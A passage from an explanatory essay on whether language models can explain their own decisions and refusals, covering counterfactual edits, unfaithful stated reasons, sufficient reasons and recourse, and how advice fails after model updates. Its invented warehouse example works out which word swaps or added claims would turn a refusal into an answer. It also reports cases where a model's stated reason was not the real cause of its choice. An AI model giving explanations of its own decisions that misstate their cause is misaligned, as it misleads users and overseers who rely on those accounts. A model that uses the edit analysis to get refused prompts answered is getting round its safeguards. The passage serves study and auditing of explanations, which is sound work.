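When models were not asked for a small change, they often proposed extreme ones. When o3 was asked to alter a house so that o3 itself would value it at more than $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the data, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. This change is valid, but it gives almost no information about where the decision boundary lies. Similarly, a model could suggest that the warehouse manager ask "How do I keep a warehouse clean?" If asked for the smallest change, it might suggest replacing "rats"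 with "rodents", which in the invented figures still leaves a refusal probability of 75%.

Mayne and colleagues also looked for the cause of these failures. Inconsistent decisions explain little. When they reworded the income question 50 times, 91% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed counterfactuals failed under every wording. Difficulty measuring distance does not fully explain the failures either, because the reasoning models picked the nearest of four options at least 98% of the time and still failed at the main task. A more likely cause is that models do not try to predict their own behaviour. In 30 samples of its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B treated the decision as if some other system would make it. Instructing it to predict its own decisions raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Ordinary training does not reward a model for predicting what it would do in another conversation.

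In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested seven open models on six sets of tasks, most of them in free text. They named a target answer, asked the model to rewrite the input to produce it, and checked whether the model gave that answer to the rewritten input. It did so in 42–99% of cases when judging the sentiment of film reviews, depending on the model, but in only 0–13% when solving school mathematics problems. In one example, they asked a Llama model to change a problem so that the answer became 25. The model changed a weight from two pounds to three, which makes the correct answer 22, and then gave 26 when asked to solve the changed problem.

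The result also depended on whether the model could still see the earlier conversation. When it could, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model reached its target on 86% of the mathematics problems, compared with 0% in a new conversation. On hypothetical decisions, such as those about loans or medical treatment, the smallest Llama model did worse when it could see the earlier conversation, reaching its target in 9% of cases, compared with 33% in a new one. So if the manager asks for a better wording and tries it in the same chat, the outcome is a poor guide to what would have happened if the manager had started with that wording.

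### Larger models do better, up to a point

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on model size. The study asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, for minimal edits that would change their own verdicts. In one task the models judged whether a film review was positive, and in the other whether one sentence followed from another. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model's edits changed its verdict 4% of the time, and the largest model's edits did so 89% of the time. On the sentence task, the smallest Qwen model succeeded 51% of the time and the largest 94%. Each doubling in size was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points.

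They adapted their procedure from Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), who concluded in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* that self-explanations cannot generally be trusted because their accuracy varies with the model and the task. The newer results suggest that much of the variation between models is due to size, but size does not explain all of it. In the tests by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, the larger Llama model beat the smaller one on all six sets of tasks, but the Mistral and Gemma pairs gave mixed results.

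Larger models more often find an edit that works, but not necessarily the smallest one. The true minimum is unknown for free text, so Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text an edit preserved. Film reviews are also an easy test, since heavy-handed praise will flip almost any verdict. In one of their examples, a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" became "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". Mayne and colleagues, who could measure the true minimum, found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success.

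Prompting for smaller, better-targeted edits can also make them fail more often. Kalyvas and colleagues asked the model to list the words behind its verdict and then change only those. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised the average similarity between the edited and original film reviews from 74% to 90%, and the edits fell more often on words that people had marked as decisive. But the share of edits that worked dropped from 92% to 82%. All ten models tested date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

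### Predicting a refusal

None of these tests involved refusals. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested an easier question, whether models can predict if they will refuse a given prompt. It used 300 requests, from clearly safe to clearly harmful, each in three wordings. Each model made its prediction, then received the same request in a new conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 95.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 93.0%, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%.

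These figures are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they look. Many of the requests were obviously safe or obviously harmful, so an outsider could probably have predicted the outcome too. The figures also depend on counting partial refusals as refusals, as Gondil did. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped to 56.8%.

For requests near the decision boundary, where a model refused one or two of the three wordings, accuracy ranged from 56% to 79%. Part of this drop comes from the design, because a model that makes the same prediction for all three wordings must get at least one wrong. Still, these are the cases that matter for a minimal-change explanation, since the smallest edit that works takes a prompt just across the boundary. Some models also erred mostly in one direction. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly predicted a refusal 60 times and wrongly predicted an answer only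 three times. A model with this bias might tell the manager that "bait" would not help when it would.

### Training a model to explain its refusals

Special training might teach models to predict their own behaviour, even if ordinary training does not. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in *Introspective Coupling*. To study refusals, they combined harmless and harmful requests with system prompts that gave the user a role, such as a certified sex-education teacher or an assistant in a children's homework programme. They recorded whether the model refused with and without the system prompt, then trained it to say how its response would change if the system prompt were absent. The training also penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour.

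The model's behaviour still drifted somewhat during training, so some of the explanations it was trained to give went out of date. Surprisingly, its explanations matched its new behaviour better than the old behaviour that Guo and colleagues had trained it to describe. Where the two differed, the explanation matched the new behaviour in 63% of cases in the refusal task, 79% in a task about hints and 82% in one about flattery. On the hints task, the researchers also altered the model's internal activations. Alterations that shifted its answer tended to shift its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.20 before training. This suggests that the trained model uses some of the same internal machinery to explain its decisions as to make them.

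In the refusal experiment, the model never learned to predict that its response would change to a refusal. Safety training had made Qwen3-8B's refusals so stable that changing the system prompt hardly ever turned an answer into a refusal, so the training data contained very few examples of this change. If one case in 200 has this label, a model that never gives it is wrong in only 0.5% of cases, and training puts little pressure on it to learn when the label applies. Guo and colleagues warn that, in the extreme case, a model simply learns to repeat the most common label. The missing prediction matters because it would reveal that the model had complied only because of the user's stated role.

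What the model did learn carried over when the researchers mixed in training on general web text or on blunt refusals of harmful requests. Both changed its refusal behaviour, but its explanations still matched its current behaviour better than its original behaviour. Filling the gap would require many more prompts on which a small change alters the decision. Such prompts are probably scarce, given how few in *Door-in-the-Face Requests* drew both refusals and answers. The experiment also tested only the removal of a system prompt that the researchers had chosen, whereas finding the smallest edit would require the model to compare many possible changes.

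### Stated reasons and tested causes

A refusal such as "I can't help with this, because hiding bodies is a crime" includes a reason, but that reason may not have caused the refusal. One can test whether it did by changing the relevant part of the prompt and running it again.

One reason to doubt a model's explanation of its refusal is that the explanation can come after the decision. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that a chat model without a reasoning stage must decide whether to refuse before it produces the first token of its reply. The reason it then gives may still be correct. Reasoning models write a chain of thought first, and this text does affect the outcome. In four open models, holding a particular chain of thought fixed made the choice between refusing and complying much more consistent.

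The reason a model gives for its choice can be badly wrong. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to drive on, and explained that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve, so the principle cannot have been the whole reason for its first choice.

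Yet the same researchers found that explanations are informative on average. They took 18 models and seven sets of questions, and had other models predict how each would answer a slightly different question, with and without its explanation of the original answer. If a₀ is the accuracy of these predictions without the explanation and a₁ the accuracy with it, their measure is

(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

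which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. An increase from 80% to 85%, for example, gives 25%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Their own explanations were also more useful than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. But in roughly 5–15% of cases, all five predicting models were wrong after reading the explanation.

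These results are compatible with the failures on minimal edits, because an explanation can identify the features that matter without showing how much they must change to alter the decision. A model's stated reason for refusing is therefore a sensible guide to which edits to test first, but the edits still need testing.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran such a test. The models chose between possible answers to a quiz question, each with a short profile, and named a fact missing from the profile of an answer they had rejected. Rastogi then added that fact to the profile and asked again. As a control, Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead. With three small open models and four options, cases where only the missing fact changed the choice were about 3.6 times as common as cases where only the irrelevant sentence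 did. The difference was not statistically significant with six options or with three other models.

The strongest result in that study came from adding an irrelevant sentence instead of the missing fact. The sentence changed the model's choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected answer that the model had named than when he added it to an answer the model had not mentioned. Without a control, a researcher could easily mistake this effect for proof of the stated reason. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile already contained the fact that the model had called missing.

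Suppose the model's stated reason for refusing the warehouse manager is that the manager has "not shown any qualification to handle poison". In the invented figures, adding "I hold a pest-control licence" lowers the refusal probability from 80% to 30%. If adding "I drive a blue van" instead lowers it to 35%, almost any extra sentence would have worked, and the qualification mattered little. If the van sentence lowers it only to 75%, the stated reason has much better support.

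To test the claim about hiding bodies, the manager could write "dispose of the rats' bodies". This makes clear that the bodies are not human but keeps every word that might have triggered the refusal. If the refusal probability stays at 80%, the stated concern probably did not cause the refusal, and the word "bodies" becomes a more likely cause. Replacing "bodies" with "carcasses" would not show which of the two was the cause, because it removes the word and clarifies the meaning at the same time.

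### Reasons that state a policy

One could object that these tests hold refusals to the wrong standard, because a reason for refusing need not describe what caused the refusal. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) propose treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. They also criticise tests that alter the input, because models can give different answers to the same prompt, removing a comma can change the output, and an unnatural edit can itself provoke a refusal. These are good reasons to use repeated runs and control edits, but they do not make testing pointless.

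The reply has some force for refusals. "I don't help people conceal a killing" can be a useful statement of policy even if it doesn't identify the words that caused the refusal. The manager can object that the stated rule does not cover rats. That objection is an appeal rather than recourse. Judging it requires knowing whether the rule exists and whether it covers the request, and both can be checked without editing the prompt.

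Problems arise when someone acts on the stated reason as though it were the cause of the refusal. A manager who explains that nobody has died may get another refusal if the model was reacting to the word "bodies". A developer who reads the same refusal may rewrite a rule that didn't cause it. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves hold that people cannot safely act on an explanation that misrepresents how the model decided. A policy statement can therefore support an appeal without being tested, but advice on what to change needs to be tested.

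## Why one refusal has many correct explanations

Several explanations of the same refusal may pass such a test. This is explanation multiplicity, in which a single decision by a single model has several equally correct explanations. Models that perform almost equally well overall can also disagree about a single prompt, but multiplicity arises even if the model never changes. It has two forms, which call for opposite advice. For some refusals, any one of several edits is enough to get an answer. For others, several parts of the prompt would each cause a refusal on their own, so the user has to change all of them.

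### When any of several edits is enough

In the invented figures for the warehouse request, the model refuses the original wording 80% of the time. Any one of three edits lowers the refusal rate below 50%, and each suggests a different explanation for the refusal.

| Edit | Refusal probability (invented) | What the edit suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "poison" becomes "bait" | 40% | The word "poison" triggers refusals |
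| "bodies" becomes "carcasses" | 45% | The model takes the bodies to be human |
| The user adds that they hold a pest-control licence | 30% | The model answers such questions mainly for qualified people |

A developer who saw only the first row might add harmless questions about poison to the training data, while one who saw only the last row might relax a rule about qualifications.

Which edit is smallest depends on how one measures size, so choosing the smallest edit does not settle which explanation to give. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out the same problem in loan decisions. A year in the job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, so the two lenders could recommend different changes to the same applicant.

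The three accounts of the warehouse refusal are compatible if the refusal depends on a combination of features. A fire needs fuel, heat and oxygen, and removing any one of them puts it out. Similarly, the model may usually refuse only when a request contains "poison" and "bodies" and gives no sign of a qualification. Each edit is then a correct but incomplete explanation.

### When several reasons are each enough

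Now suppose that the model reacts differently to the same edits. Leave the licence aside and consider only the two words.

| Prompt | Refusal probability (invented variant) |
|---|---|
| Original request | 80% |
| "poison" becomes "bait" | 75% |
| "bodies" becomes "carcasses" | 75% |
| Both changes | 10% |

If a manager changes either word alone, the probability of refusal falls from 80% to 75%. Changing both words lowers it to 10%. If the effects of the two edits simply added up, it would fall only to 70%.

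Someone who tests one word at a time would probably conclude that neither word matters. Just detecting the drop from 80% to 75% reliably would take about 1,100 runs of each wording. If the model gave the manager the word "poison" as the reason for its refusal, that explanation would be true, but replacing the word would hardly help.

The two versions of the example have different sufficient reasons. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of input features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. The model counts as refusing when its refusal probability is at least 50%. In the variant, "poison" and "bodies" are each a sufficient reason. In the original figures, if no other edits would stop the refusal, the only sufficient reason has three parts: the word "poison", the word "bodies" and the lack of a stated licence.

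### Why an edit must touch every sufficient reason

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for classifiers, the irreducible edits are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons. A hitting set contains at least one member of each set in a given collection. An edit can therefore work only if it changes something in every sufficient reason, and it is irreducible if no smaller part of it does so. Someone who knows all the irreducible edits can also work out all the sufficient reasons. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) traces the result to earlier work on diagnosing faults.

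For the first half of the proof, suppose that an edit leaves one sufficient reason untouched. Every feature in that reason keeps its value, and by definition those values guarantee a refusal whatever the rest of the prompt contains, so the model still refuses.

Second, if a set of features includes at least one from every sufficient reason, some change to those features will get an answer. Otherwise, the remaining features would fix the refusal on their own, and dropping any that are not needed for this would leave a sufficient reason with no features from the set. That is impossible, because the set includes a feature from every sufficient reason.

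The second half guarantees only that *some* change works. Replacing "poison" with "venom" also changes part of the sufficient reason, but it might not help. The result identifies which parts of the prompt have to change, but not what should replace them.

Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate the result with a small model that predicts whether a user will read or skip a text. It predicts "skip" for long texts and for short follow-ups by unknown authors, and "read" for everything else. For a short text by a known author that starts a new thread, being short and new is a sufficient reason for "read", and so is being short and by a known author. The paper lists only the first reason, but its rules imply the second. Both reasons include the length, so making the text long changes the prediction. The other irreducible edit is to make the text a follow-up and its author unknown.

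For a language model, the sufficient reasons also depend on the threshold. The original warehouse request meets the stricter 35% threshold used earlier only if the user changes both words or adds the licence. There are now two sufficient reasons, "poison" without a licence and "bodies" without a licence. Adding the licence removes both, while changing one word removes only one. The same refusal can therefore have one sufficient reason or several, depending on how reliably the user needs an answer.

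### True reasons that give useless advice

The result predicts that an explanation can name a true reason and still leave the person with nothing useful to do. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) tested how often this happens. In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a suitable home. Either fact is enough for rejection. A language model, Gemma-4-12B, explains that the family's assets are too high. This is true, but if the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, it will be rejected again because it still owns the home.

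Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision without changing what the person is asking for. To measure this exactly, the study used seven rule systems, each simplified to five to ten features. Four control access to computer systems, and three decide eligibility for food assistance, public housing and student aid in the US. A program could check every combination of features and find every sufficient reason for each denial.

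In six of the seven systems, no single reason gave recourse in 95–100% of the denials that had two or more sufficient reasons. The exception was a set of rules for a code-hosting site. Its reasons all shared one feature, the user's role, so citing any of them was enough, as the hitting-set result predicts. Denials in the benefit systems also usually had several reasons. For student aid, 3,246 of the 3,428 combinations that led to denial had more than one. These are counts of possible combinations, not real applicants, who may rarely fail several conditions at once.

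Arunkumar then gave 20 language models the rules, a request and the decision, and asked for an explanation. The models produced 141,750 explanations. Another model extracted the facts each one cited, and a program checked whether changing those facts could reverse the decision. Arunkumar also labelled 200 explanations by hand, and the automated verdict matched the hand label in 95% of cases.

Checking whether an explanation was true failed to identify the useless ones when a denial had several reasons. Arunkumar measured each check by the chance that it would score a random useful explanation above a random useless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For the 11 smallest models, checking whether the explanation named a real reason scored 0.93 when the denial had only one reason and 0.49 when it had several. Of all the explanations that cited one correct reason in full,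 37% left the person with a request that the system would still deny.

Language models did no better as judges when Arunkumar asked them whether the stated reasons were correct. Three judges gave 84–89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings scored only 0.56–0.62. They scored higher when asked whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67. A strong judge can therefore spot useless advice when asked whether following it would work.

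Explanations also became less useful as the number of reasons grew. The table gives the average share that were recourse-valid.

| Sufficient reasons for the denial | 11 small open models | Same models, asked for every rule | Five leading commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 84% |

Asking for every rule that caused the denial helped all 14 open models that had room to improve, by 14 to 61 percentage points, but the explanations became longer and usually included more irrelevant facts. Letting models reason before answering also helped, raising the share of recourse-valid explanations in four open models from 40–77% to 89–99%.

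In the three small models that Arunkumar tested, asking what the person should change made almost no difference, even though a rejected applicant would naturally ask this. Between 25% and 34% of the models' explanations cited facts that could reverse the decision, but following the advice exactly as written reversed it in only 17–21% of cases. A useful explanation has to cover every reason for the decision and propose changes that are large enough and in the right direction.

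### Refusals without written rules

All these denials came from explicit rules, whereas a language model usually learns to refuse during training. The hitting-set result still applies, because it requires only a fixed list of features and a decision for every combination of them. An auditor can supply both by choosing possible edits to a prompt and setting a threshold for the refusal rate. Six words with one synonym each give 2⁶ = 64 versions of the warehouse request, and running each one 100 times would take 6,400 runs. That would reveal every sufficient reason within the list, as long as the estimates were accurate. But a reason that is sufficient within the list may no longer be sufficient if someone adds a seventh edit, such as mentioning a licence.

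Arunkumar's percentages do not carry over directly to learned refusals. Benefit rules usually make each disqualifying condition sufficient by itself, which is why single reasons so often fail to give recourse. A learned refusal might depend on several weak signals that add up. Suppose that three words in a prompt each add one point to a score and the model refuses at two points. Any two of the words are then a sufficient reason for refusal. Because any two such pairs share a word, an explanation that named one complete pair would give recourse: changing both words would get an answer.

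Searches by Goethals and colleagues suggest that changing one word is often enough, but the researchers did not study refusals, and their algorithm tested single words first. It is therefore still unclear how often refusals have several separate reasons.

The result applies most directly to refusals by a system with several parts. Suppose a filter blocks any request that mentions "bodies", and the model itself refuses any request that mentions "poison". The two reasons are separate by design, and the manager gets an answer only if the request passes both checks. Removing only "bodies" gets the request past the filter, but the model still refuses it. The same can happen when a company gives its chatbot a written list of forbidden topics and a request touches on two of them.

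Explaining a learned refusal is probably harder than explaining a denial by rules. Gemma-4-31B gave recourse-valid explanations for 97% of denials with several reasons when it was shown the rules, but only 58% when it wasn't. For public housing, the rate fell from 100% to 15%. A model that explains its own learned refusal has no written rule to read. It might have some access to its own decision process, but the tests of self-explanation described earlier suggest that this access is limited.

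Learned refusals have the advantage that advice can be tested by making the change and running the prompt again, so nobody needs a judge to estimate whether it would work. Arunkumar's findings are a good reason to test the complete advice this way, and not just to check that each stated reason is real.

### The power to choose an explanation

When several explanations are correct, someone has to choose which to give. Barocas and colleagues argue that this choice gives lenders a new kind of power over applicants. An explanation is meant to return some control to the applicant, but one that mentions only a few features lets the lender decide which ones she hears about. Requiring the explanation to be true does not remove this power, because all the explanations the lender can choose from are true.

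Their clearest example concerns interest rates. A lender decides both whether to lend and at what rate. An applicant who learns that a higher income would have got her a loan may not realise that the loan would have had a high rate. Reducing her debt might have got her a cheaper one. The lender could let her choose which rate the explanation should aim for, or it could choose the rate it thinks suits her or the one that earns it the most.

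US credit law gives lenders considerable room in how they explain a rejection. They must give specific reasons, in practice no more than four. The official guidance suggests comparing the applicant with the average of people who only just qualified, or with the average of all applicants. The two comparisons can produce different reasons for the same rejection. A lender may also cite "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short or too long. Arunkumar notes that a letter with four reasons can still leave the applicant without recourse if a fifth reason is also enough for rejection.

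Even a lender with good intentions does not know whether the applicant could work longer hours, is caring for a relative or plans to change jobs. If it advises her to earn more and she moves to a better-paid job, she may be refused again because the model also counts length of employment. To give better advice, the lender would have to learn much more about her life, which would invade her privacy. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender has to intrude on the applicant's autonomy to support it.

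They suggest that lenders should at least disclose how they generate explanations. They also propose considering a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in another person's interest, like the one lawyers owe their clients. Disclosure would make it easier to notice a method that systematically favours the lender, but it would not tell an applicant which other explanations she could have been given. The argument rests on lenders' opportunities and incentives, not on documented abuse, but the choice of explanation can harm applicants even if nobody intends it to.

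Language models also seem to choose among reasons systematically. In a separate test, Arunkumar used an artificial rule system in which several reasons were valid and their order did not matter. When five open models each named just one reason, any two of them agreed 60–80% of the time, compared with 37–48% by chance. They tended to pick striking reasons, such as sending data to unknown websites, even when a simpler one was available. A model might similarly cite "poison" to the warehouse manager because the word stands out, even though "bodies" matters just as much.

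As with the 65-year-old loan applicant, the choice of explanation also affects who seems to be at fault. "Tell me about your qualifications" suggests that the manager left something out, whereas "I react too strongly to the word 'poison'" places the fault in the model. Both could be correct explanations of the same refusal. A provider might deliberately prefer the one that reflects better on it, though the manager can easily check any other explanations they think of without the provider's help.

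### Offering several explanations at once

The standard remedy is to give people several explanations and let them choose. Wachter and colleagues already suggested in 2017 that a varied set would often be more informative than the single closest counterfactual. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) developed this idea into DiCE, a widely used method that they describe in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*. To find k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ for a person x, DiCE solves

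minimise (1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

As in the formula of Wachter and colleagues, the first two terms penalise missing the desired decision y and moving away from the person's actual situation. The third rewards variety among the counterfactuals, measured by det(K), the determinant of a table K with the entry 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)) for each pair. For two counterfactuals at distance d, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + d)². This is 0 if they are identical and 0.75 if they are one unit apart, and it approaches 1 as d grows.

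Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on models that predicted income, loan repayment, credit risk and reoffending. Nearly all its counterfactuals were valid and different from one another, even when the researchers asked for ten at once. Simpler methods often produced duplicates. But more varied counterfactuals lie further from the person's actual situation, so they usually require bigger changes.

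A varied set of examples may still contain none that the person can use. The income model predicted that an unmarried 22-year-old woman in a service job earned no more than $50,000, and DiCE found four alternatives. Three required her to be at least 34, and one of those changed her into a 65-year-old married man with a master's degree. The fourth required her to finish professional school, work 57 hours a week and get married. DiCE can hold constant the features that cannot change, but someone has to specify them. Researchers are still extending the method. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026), for example, adds expert knowledge.

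Mothilal and colleagues tested their method without human participants. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) provides the most relevant evidence on whether people can act on several counterfactuals. Participants played career counsellors for students who had failed to get an internship. They saw each student's ratings in four skills and an explanation of the rejection, then chose up to four courses for the student to take before reapplying. The student needed the internship soon to pay the rent, and some courses ran only in certain semesters. Neither the model that rejected the student nor the method that produced the explanation used this information.

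In the first experiment, every participant worked with two kinds of explanation across different students. One was a single counterfactual, such as a set of higher skill ratings that would have succeeded. The other was "reason codes", which list the three most important skills in order. Success rates were almost the same, at 78.5% with the counterfactual and 77.2% with reason codes. But when the timetable made the suggested courses slow to complete, successful plans averaged 2.90 semesters with the counterfactual and 2.47 with reason codes, compared with two for the fastest possible plan.

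A later experiment compared reason codes with two counterfactuals shown side by side.

| Result | Two counterfactuals | Reason codes |
|---|---|---|
| Successful reapplications | 88.1% | 72.3% |
| Average semesters when both suggestions suited the timetable | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| Average semesters when one did | 2.13 | 2.34 |
| Average semesters when neither did | 2.95 | 2.36 |

The second counterfactual helped when it suited the student. When neither counterfactual was suitable, most participants followed one anyway, even though a faster, two-semester plan existed. Reason codes were less precise about what would succeed but left participants freer to plan around the timetable. The experiment tested only two counterfactuals, and a larger set might have included the two-semester plan.

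People's preferences were a poor guide to how well they did. Three quarters of participants preferred the two counterfactuals to reason codes, even though the counterfactuals led to slower plans when neither suggestion suited the timetable. This matters because some studies measure only whether people feel able to act. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024), for example, presents a questionnaire for rating explanations and acknowledges that it measures perceived rather than actual ability to act.

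Other studies support giving people more than a single example, at least for understanding. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed 252 people explanations of loan decisions. Participants understood the decisions better when the explanation gave a range, such as an income between $1,000 and $1,500, than when it gave an exact figure. For a refusal, the equivalent might be saying that "bait", "rodenticide" and "pest control product" would all work. Letting people explore freely is less clearly helpful. In *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse*, Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues (2024) compared free exploration of loan options with a guided process. People felt freer to experiment when exploring but tended to find it inefficient.

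One could instead ask people in advance what they can change. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, because a list of options may contain none that a particular person can carry out. In their experiments, though, ruling out features made it harder to find changes that were both valid and realistic. Some people may have no usable option, however long the list. Lenders may also be reluctant to offer long lists because, as Barocas and colleagues warn, enough explanations could let someone reconstruct the model.

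Offering several explanations is probably more useful for refusals than for loans, because a user who tries the wrong one loses a few seconds rather than a semester. A manager without a licence can ignore the licence suggestion and try "bait" instead. But the list has to make clear whether the user needs to make one of the changes or all of them. In the original example, changing either "poison" or "bodies" is enough, while in the variant the manager has to change both. A message that only lists the two words as reasons for the refusal wouldn't tell the manager which case applies.

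## Why an explanation can fail after a small model update

When a manager learns that "bait" works, the finding applies to one version of one model. Developers update models often, and an updated version may refuse the same wording. Recourse researchers first studied this problem with loans, because a bank may retrain its model during the months an applicant spends raising her credit score. A user can act on advice about a prompt within seconds, so the problem is minor for a single question. It matters more to a pest-control firm whose software sends the word "bait" to the model every day, or to an auditor whose report appears after the next release.

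### Why the smallest edits are the most fragile

The main argument has three premises:

1. A search for the smallest edit stops as soon as the decision flips, so the edited input ends just past the decision boundary.
2. An update moves the boundary slightly, and the person relying on the edit cannot predict in which direction.
3. The closer an input is to the boundary, the smaller the movement that puts it back on the wrong side.

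It follows that the smallest edits are the most likely to fail after an update.

To see how large the effect is, let m be the margin, meaning how far past the boundary the edited input ends. Suppose that an update changes the model's score by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation s. The edit then fails with probability

Φ(−m/s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. An edit that ends exactly on the boundary fails 50% of the time. With a margin of s it fails 16% of the time, and with a margin of 2s only 2%.

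In Wachter and colleagues' example, an applicant would have got her loan with an income of £45,000. If retraining typically moves that threshold by £2,000 (one standard deviation), raising her income to exactly £45,000 gives her an even chance of approval, while raising it to £49,000 gives her a 98% chance.

The same calculation works for the warehouse request, using a threshold of 50% and an update whose changes to refusal probabilities have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The normal distribution is an approximation because a probability cannot go below 0% or above 100%. The last column shows the results if the update also makes the model more cautious, raising refusal probabilities by 10 points on average.

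| Edit | Refusal probability before the update (invented) | Margin | Chance of failure, no average shift | Chance of failure, average shift of +10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bodies" becomes "carcasses" | 45% | 5 points | 31% | 69% |
| "poison" becomes "bait" | 40% | 10 points | 16% | 50% |
| The user adds that they hold a pest-control licence | 30% | 20 points | 2% | 16% |

The premise that the search stops just past the decision boundary is weaker for prompts than for loans. Income can rise by a pound at a time, so the smallest sufficient increase ends almost exactly on the boundary. Prompts change by whole words, and a single word can turn nearly certain refusal into nearly certain compliance. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* found few prompts that drew both refusals and answers, so such jumps may be common. A one-word edit can therefore end further from the boundary than a ten-word edit.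 The argument applies to edits that end close to the boundary, and for prompts these need not be the shortest ones.

### Evidence from decisions about people

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) proved in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* that if two changes would each get a person approved, the smaller one is at least as likely to fail under an updated model. The proof assumes that both changes cover the same distance to the decision boundary on average, so any extra length takes the person further past it. But an applicant can make a large change that runs alongside the boundary, which makes the approval no more likely to survive an update.

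They also calculated how often advice fails when a linear model's boundary moves a distance δ towards the approved side. If the search is equally likely to stop at each step once it has crossed the boundary, the distances past it follow an exponential distribution. The share of advice that fails is then

1 − e^(−ρδ)

where 1/ρ is the average distance past the boundary. For example, if people end up £1,000 past an income threshold on average, raising the threshold by £500 invalidates 39% of the advice. Raising it by £2,000 invalidates 86%.

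Rawal and colleagues trained a model on one set of data and generated advice for the people it rejected. They then trained a second model, with identical settings, on data from a later period, another place or a corrected version of the records, and checked whether it would approve people who had followed the advice. The data came from credit, education and criminal justice. All three kinds of change could invalidate advice, including advice from methods that take cause and effect into account.

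In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (2021), Black, Wang and Fredrikson retrained neural networks from different random starting points or with one training example removed. Even these small changes often invalidated counterfactuals, and choosing a counterfactual farther from the original input did not reliably help. How abruptly the network's score changed near the counterfactual mattered more. If the score changes abruptly around a point, that point can be far from the boundary in one network and still be on the wrong side in the retrained one.

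Retrained networks like these often have nearly the same overall performance but may decide individual cases differently. Researchers call a collection of such models a Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, puts two models in the same set if they differ by no more than a chosen amount on every performance measure that matters. Developers pick one model from the set partly through arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that determines a network's starting weights. The review cites evidence that counterfactuals for one model in a set often fail for another, including a 2020 study by Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci.

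*Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) tests fairly directly whether a wider margin helps. Jabbari trained 12 small neural networks with the same architecture and looked for changes that would satisfy all of them. One method found the smallest such change. The other went as far past the boundary as a fixed budget allowed, judged by the least favourable network. Jabbari then checked the results on 50 networks that neither method had used. The table gives the share of people for whom every network in the group accepted the change, at the larger of two budgets.

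| Data | Smallest change: 12 known networks | Smallest change: 50 new networks | Widest margin: 12 known networks | Widest margin: 50 new networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (US) | 100% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Reoffending (US) | 92% | 0% | 92% | 90% |
| Company bankruptcy (Poland) | 94% | 0% | 88% | 78% |
| Credit (Germany) | 94% | 0% | 76% | 14% |

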